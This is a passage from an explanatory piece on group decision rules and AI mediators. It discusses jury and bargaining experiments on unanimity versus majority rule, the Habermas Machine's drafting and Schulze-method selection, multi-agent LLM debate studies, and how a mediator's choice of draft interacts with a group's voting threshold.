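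These are averages over six to ten groups for each combination, so the individual figures are uncertain. The groups with three women under majority rule don't fit the theory, which predicts near-equality there. All the participants were white and not Hispanic, and nobody chaired the discussions. Still, Karpowitz and colleagues advise using unanimity when women are outnumbered and majority rule when they are a large majority.

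People on opposite sides of a deep political divide can deliberate well together. *Building bridges across political divides* (Caluwaerts and Deschouwer, 2013) reports an experiment in Belgium, where politics is split between Dutch and French speakers. The experiment varied both the decision rule and whether groups included citizens from both sides. The rule strongly predicted the quality of the discussion, but mixed groups deliberated better than single-language groups under every rule.

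### Trading across issues and holding out for more

Jurors have little to offer a dissenter except arguments, but committees can also change the proposal. A veto in a committee can therefore push the group to find a deal that is better for everyone, or it can encourage members to hold out, as Buchanan and Tullock warned.

In this example, three library managers, Dina, Eli and Fay, have three questions to settle. Each number is how much a manager gains or loses if the group says yes to a question.

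| | Sunday opening | Late evenings | New van for Fay's branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | +6 | −2 | −1 |
| Eli | −2 | +6 | −1 |
| Fay | −3 | −3 | +8 |

If they vote on each proposal separately and on its merits, all three fail by two to one. Under majority rule, Dina and Eli can do better by passing the first two as a package. They gain 4 each and Fay loses 6, for a net gain of 2. They have no reason to include the van, because they don't need Fay's vote. Under unanimity, Fay would block that package, so they have a reason to add the van. With the van included, Dina and Eli gain 3 each and Fay gains 2, for a total of 8.

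Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman (1988), in *Group negotiation*, found that small groups with a mixture of shared and opposed interests were more likely to combine their interests and reach a higher total under unanimity than under majority rule. Groups with majority rule and an explicit agenda divided resources more unequally and more often formed coalitions against the remaining party. In a follow-up, *Negotiation in small groups*, Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) compared taking issues in sequence with settling them as a package. Of the four combinations of decision rule and agenda, majority rule with issues in sequence produced the least beneficial agreements. Unanimity may protect a group from a bad agenda because a member with a veto can refuse to settle the first issue before hearing about the others.

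Even after the van is in the package, Fay can refuse to sign until the others give her more. If that extra comes out of Dina's and Eli's gains, holding out only redistributes the benefits, and the delay hurts everyone. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, isolated this problem by using a game with nothing to trade.

Forty-eight Oxford students, in groups of three, divided £20. A member proposed a split and everyone voted. If the proposal failed, the pot shrank by 10% and they tried again. In theory, each player can expect £6 after a failure, a third of the remaining £18, so an offer of £6 or slightly more should win a vote. Under majority rule, the proposer should therefore offer one person £6, give the other nothing and keep £14. Under unanimity, the proposer has to offer both of them £6 and keeps £8.

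The students were more generous to their partners than this, but under majority rule they learned to leave someone out. In the first period, about half the proposals were equal splits and one in five gave somebody nothing. Over the last ten periods, 78% did. Under unanimity, almost every proposal offered each player at least 30% of the pot.

That protection came with more refusals. In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Some of this gap would appear even if people voted the same way under both rules, because three approvals are harder to get than two. But individuals also refused more often under unanimity. When offered about £6, the amount theory recommends, 64% refused under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. About 90% accepted better offers under either rule. Miller and Vanberg think the difference comes from fear of exclusion. Someone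 who refuses £6 under majority rule may get nothing next time, a risk that unanimity removes.

Each failed proposal shrinks a £20 pot by £2, so at these rates the average first-round proposal costs the group 60p under unanimity and 26p under majority rule. Many people would pay the extra 34p for unanimity to avoid being the one who gets nothing. Holding out earned very little. In the few cases the researchers could follow, players refused 28% of the pot on average and were then offered 32%. If that means 32% of the remaining £18, they gained about 16p while the group lost £2.

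The loss from unanimity could be much larger where delay does more harm. The students also couldn't talk to each other. In the experiment in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, participants could talk, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end before anyone made a proposal. Unanimity led to longer talk there too. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. Unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in both small and large groups, but the gap was no wider in large groups, although Buchanan and Tullock had expected the burden of unanimity to grow with group size.

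A group may do better to wait if the benefits of a deal are likely to grow. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* describes a theoretical result by Eraslan and Merlo that majority rule can make groups settle too early in that situation. Members of the current winning coalition have reason to take the deal now because a later coalition may exclude them.

### Agreement that nobody believes in

A holdout can also give in without being persuaded. Pseudoconsensus occurs when members vote for a proposal, or let it pass, without agreeing with it. They may be tired, embarrassed to be the last one objecting, or convinced that the others will never move. This is mostly a danger under unanimity, because under majority rule nobody needs the last few votes and a dissenter can vote no.

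Researchers have to ask people privately to detect pseudoconsensus, because a reluctant yes counts the same as an enthusiastic one in a vote. Hastie and colleagues did so after the mock trials and found that jurors under the ten-vote rule were the most confident in their verdicts. According to Saltzburg, even the dissenters on those juries expressed more confidence than jurors on unanimous juries, all of whom had voted for the verdict. Some of the unanimous jurors may have merely gone along, or a longer discussion may have given them a better sense of how doubtful the case was. Jurors who didn't need unanimity rated their own deliberations as less careful and less serious, which fits the second explanation.

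Compromise makes this harder to judge. Only about a quarter of jurors favoured second-degree murder before discussion, yet 13 of 23 juries under each rule chose it. Saltzburg suspects that real juries often return that verdict because they must be unanimous and it is a middle option. A juror who wanted manslaughter may be accepting it as a fair settlement rather than giving up. But the mock juries chose it just as often when they needed only eight votes, so pressure for unanimity can't be the whole explanation.

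Not all lone dissenters give in, either. *Hung Juries*, which draws on a study of real felony trials, reports an outcome similar to that of *Twelve Angry Men*, the film in which one juror wins over the other eleven, in more than 12% of the trials where a large majority favoured conviction on the first vote. *A Jury of One* cites mock-jury research in which minorities arguing for acquittal won over their colleagues more easily than minorities arguing for conviction.

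The same felony research found that juries deadlocked mainly because of ambiguous evidence, poor group dynamics and attitudes about fairness. These causes are little like a bargainer's demand for a larger share, so someone who treats every holdout as a bargainer will misread a juror who isn't convinced.

Members can also give in because they don't know they have allies. *Criminal jury verdicts aren't really unanimous (2013)*, a blog post, describes three or four jurors who would each object if somebody else did first. None of them objects in a show of hands, but a secret ballot would show them that others disagree too. The post makes an argument rather than reporting an experiment, but the mechanism is plausible, and it applies to an AI mediator that collects opinions separately. If two members of a five-person board each write that they have doubts, the mediator can tell the group that two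 people have doubts without naming them.

### When the members are language models

Researchers now run similar comparisons with groups of language-model agents that discuss a question and settle on an answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies (2026)*, a survey of the field, reports that 20.6% of the systems it classifies use unanimity as the stopping rule, meaning the agents deliberate until they all give the same answer.

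In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues changed only how a group of AI agents decided. Three copies of Meta's Llama 3 model, each playing a different expert, discussed questions from six standard tests. Under the "consensus" procedures, the agents worked on one shared answer until more than half, more than 66% or all of them accepted it. Under the "voting" procedures, they kept several answers open and then chose between them. These are the scores for the smaller version of the model.

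| Test | Shared answer, majority accepts | Shared answer, all accept | Vote between answers (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.2 | 54.2 | 51.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 36.4 | 36.3 | 31.1 |
| GPQA (specialist knowledge) | 32.3 | 30.0 | 29.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 43.1 | 43.4 | 56.7 |
| StrategyQA (several-step reasoning) | 59.9 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 27.8 | 28.2 | 54.8 |

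Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge questions, where it gained 2.8% on average, and voting suits reasoning, where it gained 13.2%. Almost all of the reasoning gain comes from two of the three tests. These results compare two ways of working, not majority rule and unanimity. Requiring all three agents, rather than most of them, to accept a shared answer never changed the score by more than 2.3 points, which is about how much scores varied between repeated runs. The gain on the murder mysteries came from keeping several answers under consideration.

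The threshold probably mattered so little because the agents agreed so readily. Groups working on a shared answer needed 1.42 rounds on average. Groups that voted took 3.38, but they weren't allowed to vote until after the third turn, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. When agents could approve as many answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59% of those discussions ended with no decision. Miller and Vanberg's students agreed much less readily. The agents ran on Llama 3, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones, which may well argue differently.

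Even a perfect replication with better models would provide little evidence about a dispute over Sunday opening, because the test questions have right answers and every agent is trying to find them. An agent that abandons a wrong answer improves the group's result, whether it was persuaded or just agreeable. But if a board member who doesn't want to work on Sundays gives in, the group loses track of what that member wants without having corrected an error. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus helps on knowledge questions because several agents check each statement. Such checking could help a board get its visitor figures right, but it can't settle how much a free Sunday is worth. Unlike board members, the agents also don't have to live with the decision.

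### What can go wrong under each rule

Under majority rule, a mediator needs to be most careful once the draft has enough support. The mock juries stopped listening at about that point, and the students learned to give the third player nothing. A mediator that stops revising when three of five board members approve would repeat both failures. It could miss a factual correction that only the other two can supply, or a change like Fay's van that barely hurts the majority and greatly helps someone else. If it drafts one issue at a time, it will have trouble seeing such trades.

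Collecting opinions in writing should remove some of the inequality that Karpowitz and colleagues measured, because members can't interrupt each other. But a member who expects to lose may write two lines while a confident colleague writes two pages, and a mediator could easily give the longer text more room in the draft.

Under unanimity, members in the minority have the group's attention because any member can block a decision. One may hold out for a larger share, and a mediator that improves the offer after every refusal teaches everyone to refuse. Another may have a real objection but drop it after several drafts just to finish the meeting. The usual remedies conflict, because deadlines and pressure discourage holding out but also lead more members to vote for proposals they don't agree with. A mediator therefore needs to find out why a member is refusing before it tries to get a yes.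 It needs to ask in private, where the member can admit to being unconvinced without having to defend that position to the group.

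## How a language model drafts a statement for a divided group

Group members give the Habermas Machine their views in private, both before it drafts a statement and after they have read a draft. Most later work on AI mediators builds on or disputes the experiment that introduced the machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. Each group spent about an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service.

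### Two elections for one draft

For each question, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion, which is 65 words long on average.
2. A language model reads the group's opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The software runs an election with the predicted rankings as ballots and keeps the winner.
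5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 a few times, it shows the winners to the members, who rank them. A second election, this time with real ballots, picks the first group statement.
6. Members write critiques of that statement, again in private. The software drafts new candidates from the opinions, the critiques and the first statement, and the members rank the results.
7. Members choose between the first statement and the revised one.

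The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on how those participants had ranked statements. They also tested versions of the system with parts removed. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4, which discards the losing drafts, did the most to produce statements that members endorsed.

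If the second model mispredicts a member's opinion, the software casts the wrong ballot for that member in the first election. The member can't always correct this in the second election, because the drafts they would have liked may already be gone. Tessler and colleagues warn that this could happen more often to people who write in non-standard English or who struggle to put their views into words. They suggest letting members see and correct the predictions.

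Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft wins. If none does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method settles the cycle by comparing the sizes of the victories. Tessler and colleagues chose it because near-copies don't split the vote. Suppose three members of the library board want Sunday opening, two don't, and the model writes three versions of a draft in favour and one draft against. If members could vote only for their favourite, the three supporters might each pick a different version, and the draft against would win with two votes. Under the Schulze method, each version in favour beats it by three to two.

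Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) also worry about this feature in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. The method counts how many people prefer one draft to another but ignores how strongly the rest object, so it chooses a draft by something like majority rule, whatever rule the group itself uses. In the experiment, the group had no decision rule, since nobody voted on whether to adopt the winning statement.

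### What members thought of the drafts

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues set up 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

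The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, and longer statements generally did better. After the researchers adjusted for length, members still reported agreeing more with the machine's statements.

Another 155 raters, who hadn't been in the groups, also compared the statements. They found the machine's clearer, more informative, more logical and better at capturing the majority view. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view, summarised the opinions fairly or polarised people. The paper's opening summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. The closest support for that claim seems to be that the raters thought the human mediators were more likely to have written down their own opinions.

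This contest left out the critiques, so it covers only first drafts. Critiques do seem to help. In the three main cohorts, members preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have liked it because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the software wrote some of the new statements without them. Members ranked the statements based on their critiques above the others. A human mediator might also write a better second draft after reading the same critiques, but the mediators in the contest didn't get to revise their drafts.

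### Changes of opinion

Before and after the session, members rated a position such as "taxes are too high" from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on the two sides. A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if everyone is on the same side.

Group agreement rose by about eight points on average. When one member crosses from the minority to the majority, agreement rises by 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one crossing for every five discussions. In the first main cohort, the share of groups entirely on one side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, and the other two cohorts changed similarly.

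Those groups might not have passed anything under unanimity rule. Their members counted as being on one side if they only slightly agreed with a broad position. Five people can all think taxes are too high, for example, and still reject every tax cut on offer.

To test whether seeing other people's arguments was enough to bring members together without mediation, the researchers had members of 75 more groups read and rate one another's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement in these groups didn't change. In the main cohorts, the members who most endorsed the final statement also moved furthest in their ratings towards other members' original views. This fits the idea that a good statement helped people to shift, although people who were already shifting may also have liked the statement more.

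The convergence may come mainly from having somebody combine the private opinions into one text, whether that is a person or an AI. An exploratory analysis found a similar movement in the rounds where members preferred the human mediator's statement. A language model can write such a text faster than a person can.

Members gave their second rating immediately after the session, so the results don't show whether the changes lasted. No policy depended on the outcome either. But members rated privately, so they were less likely to be giving in to colleagues.

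The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people to match the UK population, and the researchers repeated the procedure with them. Every group considered the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. Opinions on Brexit didn't change, but support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

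When many separate groups move the same way, either they found the same arguments convincing or the software pushed them. Tessler and colleagues tested the second explanation by checking whether opinions moved more towards a position when the statements leaned that way. They found no statistically significant relationship, but the estimate was in the direction that a push from the software would produce. The test therefore makes a large bias less likely but can't rule out a small one.

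### How much weight the minority had

Members started on different sides in about 77% of the discussions in the main cohorts. The majority then grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%, depending on the cohort. The pull towards the majority was probably stronger than these figures suggest. A majority has more members to lose, so minorities would grow more often if everybody were equally likely to switch sides.

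The researchers also measured how far the text of each group statement leaned towards either side. They used a text-embedding model, which turned each passage into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. For each question, they embedded a sentence answering yes and one answering no, and drew a line between the two. They then placed every opinion and group statement at the nearest point on that line.

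Suppose opinions on Sunday opening are scored from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes". The three supporters on the library board write opinions that average 0.8, and the two opponents average 0.2. A group statement at 0.56 is 40% of the way from the majority's average to the minority's, so the minority weight is 0.4, the same as the opponents' share of the board. A statement at 0.5 would give them a weight of 0.5. Tessler and colleagues estimated these weights by regression across many groups, separately for each kind of split, and averaged the results.

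Minority members made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. This weight rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority then criticises it, and the revision moves towards the minority's views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a different pattern when language models summarise opinions for outside readers: they represent minority opinions less well than others.

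The measure is rough. Positions on the line explain only about 41% of the variation in members' own ratings of the question. It also reduces a paragraph to a single number between yes and no. A statement that just records the disagreement, such as "Some of us want Sunday opening and others don't", could land near the middle, and so could a compromise that might suit nobody, such as "the library should open on alternate Sundays, with volunteers". In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that the measure is imperfect, because common ground often involves an idea that wasn't in any of the original opinions.

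It also defines a minority only by its answer to the main question. A board member who supports Sunday opening for a reason nobody else shares belongs to the majority, even if the statement leaves that reason out.

Chooi and colleagues object that the weights are averages. If half the statements ignored the minority and the other half gave it a weight of 0.58, the average would still be 0.29. They want any group of members to be able to block a draft if they all prefer enough of the same alternatives, with larger groups needing fewer. With 16 drafts, two members out of five could block a draft if they both preferred the same ten others. A lone member would need to prefer 13 others. This would protect a minority from the drafts it likes least, but it wouldn't ensure that the winning draft mentions its view.

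Members might also endorse a statement because it is vague enough for each of them to read it differently. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this on the Habermas Machine's data. They had a language model play about 30 people with different outlooks and judge whether each statement would permit various concrete cases. The ambiguity score for each case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of verdicts that the statement would permit it. The score is 1 when the verdicts split evenly, 0.36 when they split nine to one and 0 when they all agree. The statement's overall score is the average across cases.

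In groups that began with people on both sides, fewer members strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and more were neutral or agreed only slightly. The share who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents, so a mediator may not get past a veto by making its statement vaguer.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Dong and colleagues compared the simulated judgements with those of real people on only one subject, university speech policy, and found a moderate correlation (0.48). The vaguer statements may also have differed in other ways, such as length. The finding isn't fully independent of the original work, because Michiel Bakker co-wrote both papers.

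### Members who never speak to each other

Human mediators sometimes meet each party alone and then put a proposal to everyone, a method called caucus mediation. The Habermas Machine takes this to an extreme, because the group's members never meet. Nobody can interrupt others or dominate the conversation, and members can state unpopular views anonymously. But they also can't ask each other questions, build trust or notice that someone is upset.

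In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, doubts that this counts as deliberation. He compares it to isolating people in pods where they can talk only to a machine. He also points out that Tessler and colleagues measured agreement but not whether members came to respect or understand each other. Their 2026 paper partly addresses this. In surveys after the sessions, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. These findings don't show how participants felt about the people who held those viewpoints, which could matter much more to a library board whose members have to work together next month than to strangers in an online study.

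Under caucus mediation, members don't talk to each other, so a fact that one member knows reaches the others only if it gets into a draft. Experiments with live discussion give some idea of what members lose by not talking. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), members of each group started with different facts. Groups with a language model as facilitator shared 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no facilitator, while human facilitators made no significant difference.

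Helping members privately has advantages, though. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 92 groups of three had to choose the best candidate. Facilitating the whole group brought out more of the relevant information, but groups made better use of what came out when the model helped members individually. With individual help, they chose correctly in nearly every case where at least one member had enough information to see the right answer.

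A facilitator also doesn't necessarily make people feel more heard. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), participants' average score for feeling heard was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either of two kinds of AI facilitation. People who are already talking to each other may feel heard enough without one.

### Statements that record a disagreement

Some critics object to the system's aim as well as its method. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández argued that the design treats agreement as necessary, because the process can't end with members finding that their positions are irreconcilable. In his reading of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, people who deliberate must be open to agreement, but they needn't reach it. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* raises related doubts about the kind of agreement an automatic consensus generator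 produces. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), Habermas said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and seemed to be using his name for promotion. Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues describe a broader aim using the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. On this account, a group statement can say "we believe this", but it can also say that the group agrees on X and disagrees on Y. Members might also accept a statement they dislike because they think the process was fair. The software's draft is a proposal that members can change or reject.

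This answers part of Palomo Hernández's objection. He says the system presents its final statement as closed to further debate, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a proposal. But he is right that the procedure always produces a winner, because members rank the statements they are shown and cannot use the ranking to reject them all.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a designer could prompt the drafting model to highlight disagreement. The software would still choose whichever draft it predicts members will rank highest, though, and they may prefer a warm paragraph about shared values to an accurate account of their disagreement.

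A high rating also means something different when the statement describes a disagreement. All five library board members could endorse the sentence "we agree that working parents need weekend access, and we disagree about asking staff to work on Sundays". That would be a useful start to a meeting, but the library would still be closed on Sundays. A mediator therefore needs to tell members whether it is asking them to confirm a description or approve a proposal. The original experiment asked participants how strongly they agreed with a statement, which they could have taken either way.

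### Larger groups and absent members

Tessler and colleagues tested groups of about five people. A language model can read a thousand opinions, but they warn that a statement designed to please a thousand people could end up short and bland. They suggest working in stages. For a thousand residents, the software would draft a statement for each of 100 virtual tables of ten, then combine those statements ten at a time until one remained.

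This would let residents check the work at each stage, but it could lose the views of minorities scattered across tables. Suppose 100 of the thousand residents share an objection and each sits at a different table. If every table's statement leaves out its lone dissenter's view, an objection held by a tenth of the residents disappears after the first stage. If the same 100 people filled ten tables, they would write ten statements that included the objection, and the next stage couldn't easily ignore them.

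Another way to include more people is to let software take part for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent. The agent interviews the user, keeps notes on their views and can join discussions while the user is away. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The Schulze method then picks a winner, as in the Habermas Machine. At the time of the paper, 159 agents had taken part in 140 deliberations.

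The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within the same discussion, with higher scores meaning more similar texts. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while those based on a fresh interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 of the opinions came from fresh interviews, and the people who agreed to be interviewed may already have had more varied views. Still, the agents often seem to have given the model's usual answer instead of the user's. An election among such agents could show a consensus that their users don't share.

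Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a statement, and concluded that the more closely a statement represents everyone, the harder it is to act on. Two language models judged the statements for ten discussions. The first pair of columns below shows how often each judge rated a statement as representing a participant better than a simple one-step draft did. The second pair shows each judge's score for how concrete the statements were, from 1 to 5.

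| Method | Represents members: GPT judge | Represents members: Claude judge | Concrete: GPT judge | Concrete: Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step draft | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One-step draft, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Habermolt's own method | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The GPT judge rated the specific drafts much less representative, but the Claude judge rated them far more representative than the simple draft and nearly as representative as the statements from Habermolt's own method. A trade-off between being specific and being representative is plausible, since naming a date or a budget gives people something to oppose, but real members would need to judge the statements before a designer relied on it.

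Users can correct what their agents have written, and a weekly email reminds them to look. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site's own system and had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. In the Habermas Machine, members' critiques raised the minority's weight from 0.29 to 0.36. Habermolt has no separate round of critiques, so a user whose view is missing from the winning statement has to notice the omission and edit what the agent wrote. If a group with a unanimity rule counted the agents' rankings as consent, most members would be approving a text without checking what their agents had said for them.

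## Choosing the draft that fits the decision rule

When an AI mediator picks one draft from many, its selection rule may not match the group's decision rule, so the group may reject the draft. How often that happens depends on the mediator's selection formula and on how well it predicts members' reactions.

### Three drafts for the library board

Suppose a mediator writes three drafts about opening the library on Sundays for the five board members, Gita, Hugo, Ines, Jon and Kim. Draft A would open the library every Sunday, draft B would run a short trial with volunteers, and draft C would open the library on alternate Sundays. The members would rate the drafts from 1 to 7 as shown below, and each would vote for any draft they rate 5 or higher. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five ratings multiplied together.

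| Draft | Gita | Hugo | Ines | Jon | Kim | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5.2 | 4.60 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 5.22 | 3 | 4 |

All three drafts pass under majority rule, B and C pass if four fifths must approve, and only B passes under unanimity. A mediator that picks the highest mean or geometric mean would offer C, which Kim could block under unanimity. A mediator that picks the highest minimum would offer B. But B is an odd choice for a board that decides by majority, because C would also pass and four of the five members prefer it.

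A strict decision rule leaves the mediator few drafts to choose from, so its selection rule matters less. If the board needs every vote, only B can pass. If it needs three votes, all three drafts can pass, and the mediator's designer has in effect chosen between them by setting the selection rule. The designer therefore has the most influence in groups where drafts pass most easily.

### From the mean to the minimum

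Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, describe a forerunner of the Habermas Machine that chose between drafts with a welfare function. This is a formula that turns members' individual ratings of a draft into one score for the group. They used a family of these functions that differ only in a number, α, which sets how heavily unequal ratings count against a draft. If the *n* members' ratings are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the score is:

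*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + *u*₂^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, the score is the ordinary mean, which economists call the utilitarian function. When α is 1, the last exponent would require dividing by zero, so the score is the geometric mean instead. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the lowest rating in the group. This version is named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off person fares.

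*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives an example of how the mean and the geometric mean can compare the same texts differently. One text is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both have a mean of 2. With two people, though, multiplying the values gives 4 for the first text and 3 for the second, so the geometric mean is higher for the text with even support.

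For the library board, C wins when α is below 2 and B wins when it is above 2, with both drafts scoring 5 at exactly 2. A designer who chose the geometric mean (α = 1) as a compromise would therefore still offer the board C, which Kim could block. Draft A never wins for any α of 0 or more, because C has both a higher total and more even ratings.

None of these functions includes the minimum rating each member requires to approve a draft. If the board members would vote for any draft they rated 3 or higher, C would pass unanimously, and choosing B would give up some satisfaction without any benefit. If they required at least a 6, no draft would pass unanimously and B would get no votes. The ratings and welfare scores would be the same in every case.

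The functions also treat one member's 3 as equal to another's, but Kim may rate more harshly than the others. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call it questionable to compare the strength of different people's preferences directly. This was one reason the Habermas Machine used rankings. Another was the risk that members would exaggerate their ratings.

### The Schulze method

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, compares drafts two at a time using members' rankings. On the library board, A beats both B and C by three to two, because Gita, Hugo and Ines prefer it to either one. C beats B by four to one. A wins because it beats both other drafts.

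The method needs more steps when no draft beats all the others. Imagine a committee of nine choosing between drafts P, Q and R. Four members rank them P, Q, R, three rank them R, P, Q, and two rank them Q, R, P. P then beats Q by 7 to 2, Q beats R by 6 to 3, and R beats P by 5 to 4.

1. The method looks for chains of victories that lead from one draft to another. P beats Q directly, and it also reaches R through Q.
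2. Each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. The chain from P through Q to R contains a 7 and a 6, so its strength is 6.
3. For each pair, the method compares the strongest chain in each direction. P reaches R with strength 6, and R reaches P with strength 5. P reaches Q with strength 7, and Q reaches P, through R, with strength 5.
4. A draft wins if no other draft has a stronger chain to it than it has in return. Here P wins, and the method has in effect set aside R's narrow victory over it.

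The library board's majority preferences don't form a cycle, so the three-member majority gets its favourite, draft A. That suits majority rule but not unanimity, because A is the draft that Jon and Kim are both ready to block.

Other ways of counting rankings are better for minorities, but they don't select B either. *Optimal Voting* (2026) compares scoring rules, which give each draft points according to its place in each member's ranking. As groups grow, the scoring rule that does best on average for the worst-off member is to choose the draft that the fewest people rank last. On the library board, three members rank B last, two rank A last and nobody ranks C last, so that rule selects C.

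Chooi and colleagues' blocking test also leaves only C. Jon and Kim both prefer two of the three drafts to A, which is enough for two people in five to block it. Gita, Hugo and Ines can block B in the same way. So a test designed to protect groups from drafts they dislike would remove the only draft that everybody would accept.

A ranking doesn't show whether a member would vote for a draft. If Gita, Hugo and Ines rated B at 4 instead of 5, their rankings would stay the same, but B would get only two votes and fail under every rule. One fix is to add the status quo to the ranking as an extra option. A member should be willing to approve any draft they rank above "the library stays closed on Sundays". The software could then discard the drafts that too few members prefer to the status quo, and use the Schulze method to choose from the rest.

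It is less clear how often the Schulze method goes wrong in practice. Chooi and colleagues had a language model write 100 statements on each topic and rank them on behalf of 100 invented voters. They tested each voting rule on a random 20 statements and 20 voters, and measured how far any group of voters exceeded the threshold for blocking the winner. On abortion, the average excess was 1.1 percentage points for the Schulze method, 8.7 for choosing the statement with the most first places, and 6.1 for choosing at random. A rule in which voters gradually eliminate the statements they like least had an average excess of 0.1 points. The Schulze method's excess was about ten times larger than that, but still small. The method probably has fewer chances to go badly wrong with a larger electorate and many similar statements than with a board of five and three drafts.

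### How prediction errors add up

The library example uses the ratings members would actually give. A mediator has to predict those ratings when it chooses between drafts that nobody has read yet, and the decision rule determines how much its mistakes matter.

Suppose that each member is 90% likely to approve the chosen draft, independently of the others. The draft then passes with these probabilities.

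| Members | Majority rule | Four fifths | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 92% | 59% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 89% | 28% |

A larger group makes the result safer under majority rule, because a few wrong predictions no longer matter, but riskier under unanimity, because the mediator could be wrong about any one member. For a draft to have a 90% chance of passing unanimously, each member must be about 98% likely to approve it in a group of five, and about 99% likely in a group of twelve.

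Members' approvals are rarely independent, and that helps. A draft may please everyone if it is well judged or put everyone off if it contains a blunder. In the extreme case where members always approve or refuse together, the draft passes 90% of the time under any rule. Real groups presumably fall somewhere between independence and this extreme, though when members are on opposite sides, a change that wins over one can lose another.

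Once approvals are uncertain, the draft with the highest minimum is no longer the obvious choice under unanimity. Suppose each of five members is 80% likely to approve one draft, while four are 99% likely to approve another and the fifth is 70% likely to. The minimum favours the first draft, by 80% to 70%. But if approvals are independent, the first draft has only a 33% chance of getting all five votes, and the second has a 67% chance. The best rule for getting a unanimous vote is then to choose the draft with the highest product of approval probabilities. This gives the same ranking as the geometric mean, applied to approval probabilities instead of ratings.

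The minimum is also harder to estimate than the mean. Suppose each predicted rating is typically off by about one point (a standard deviation of 1, with errors following a bell curve). Most of the errors cancel out in the mean of five, which is typically off by 0.45. The predicted minimum is the lowest of the five predictions, so a draft like B, which all five members would rate 5, gets a predicted minimum of about 3.8 on average, and noise makes a draft with even support look as if somebody dislikes it.

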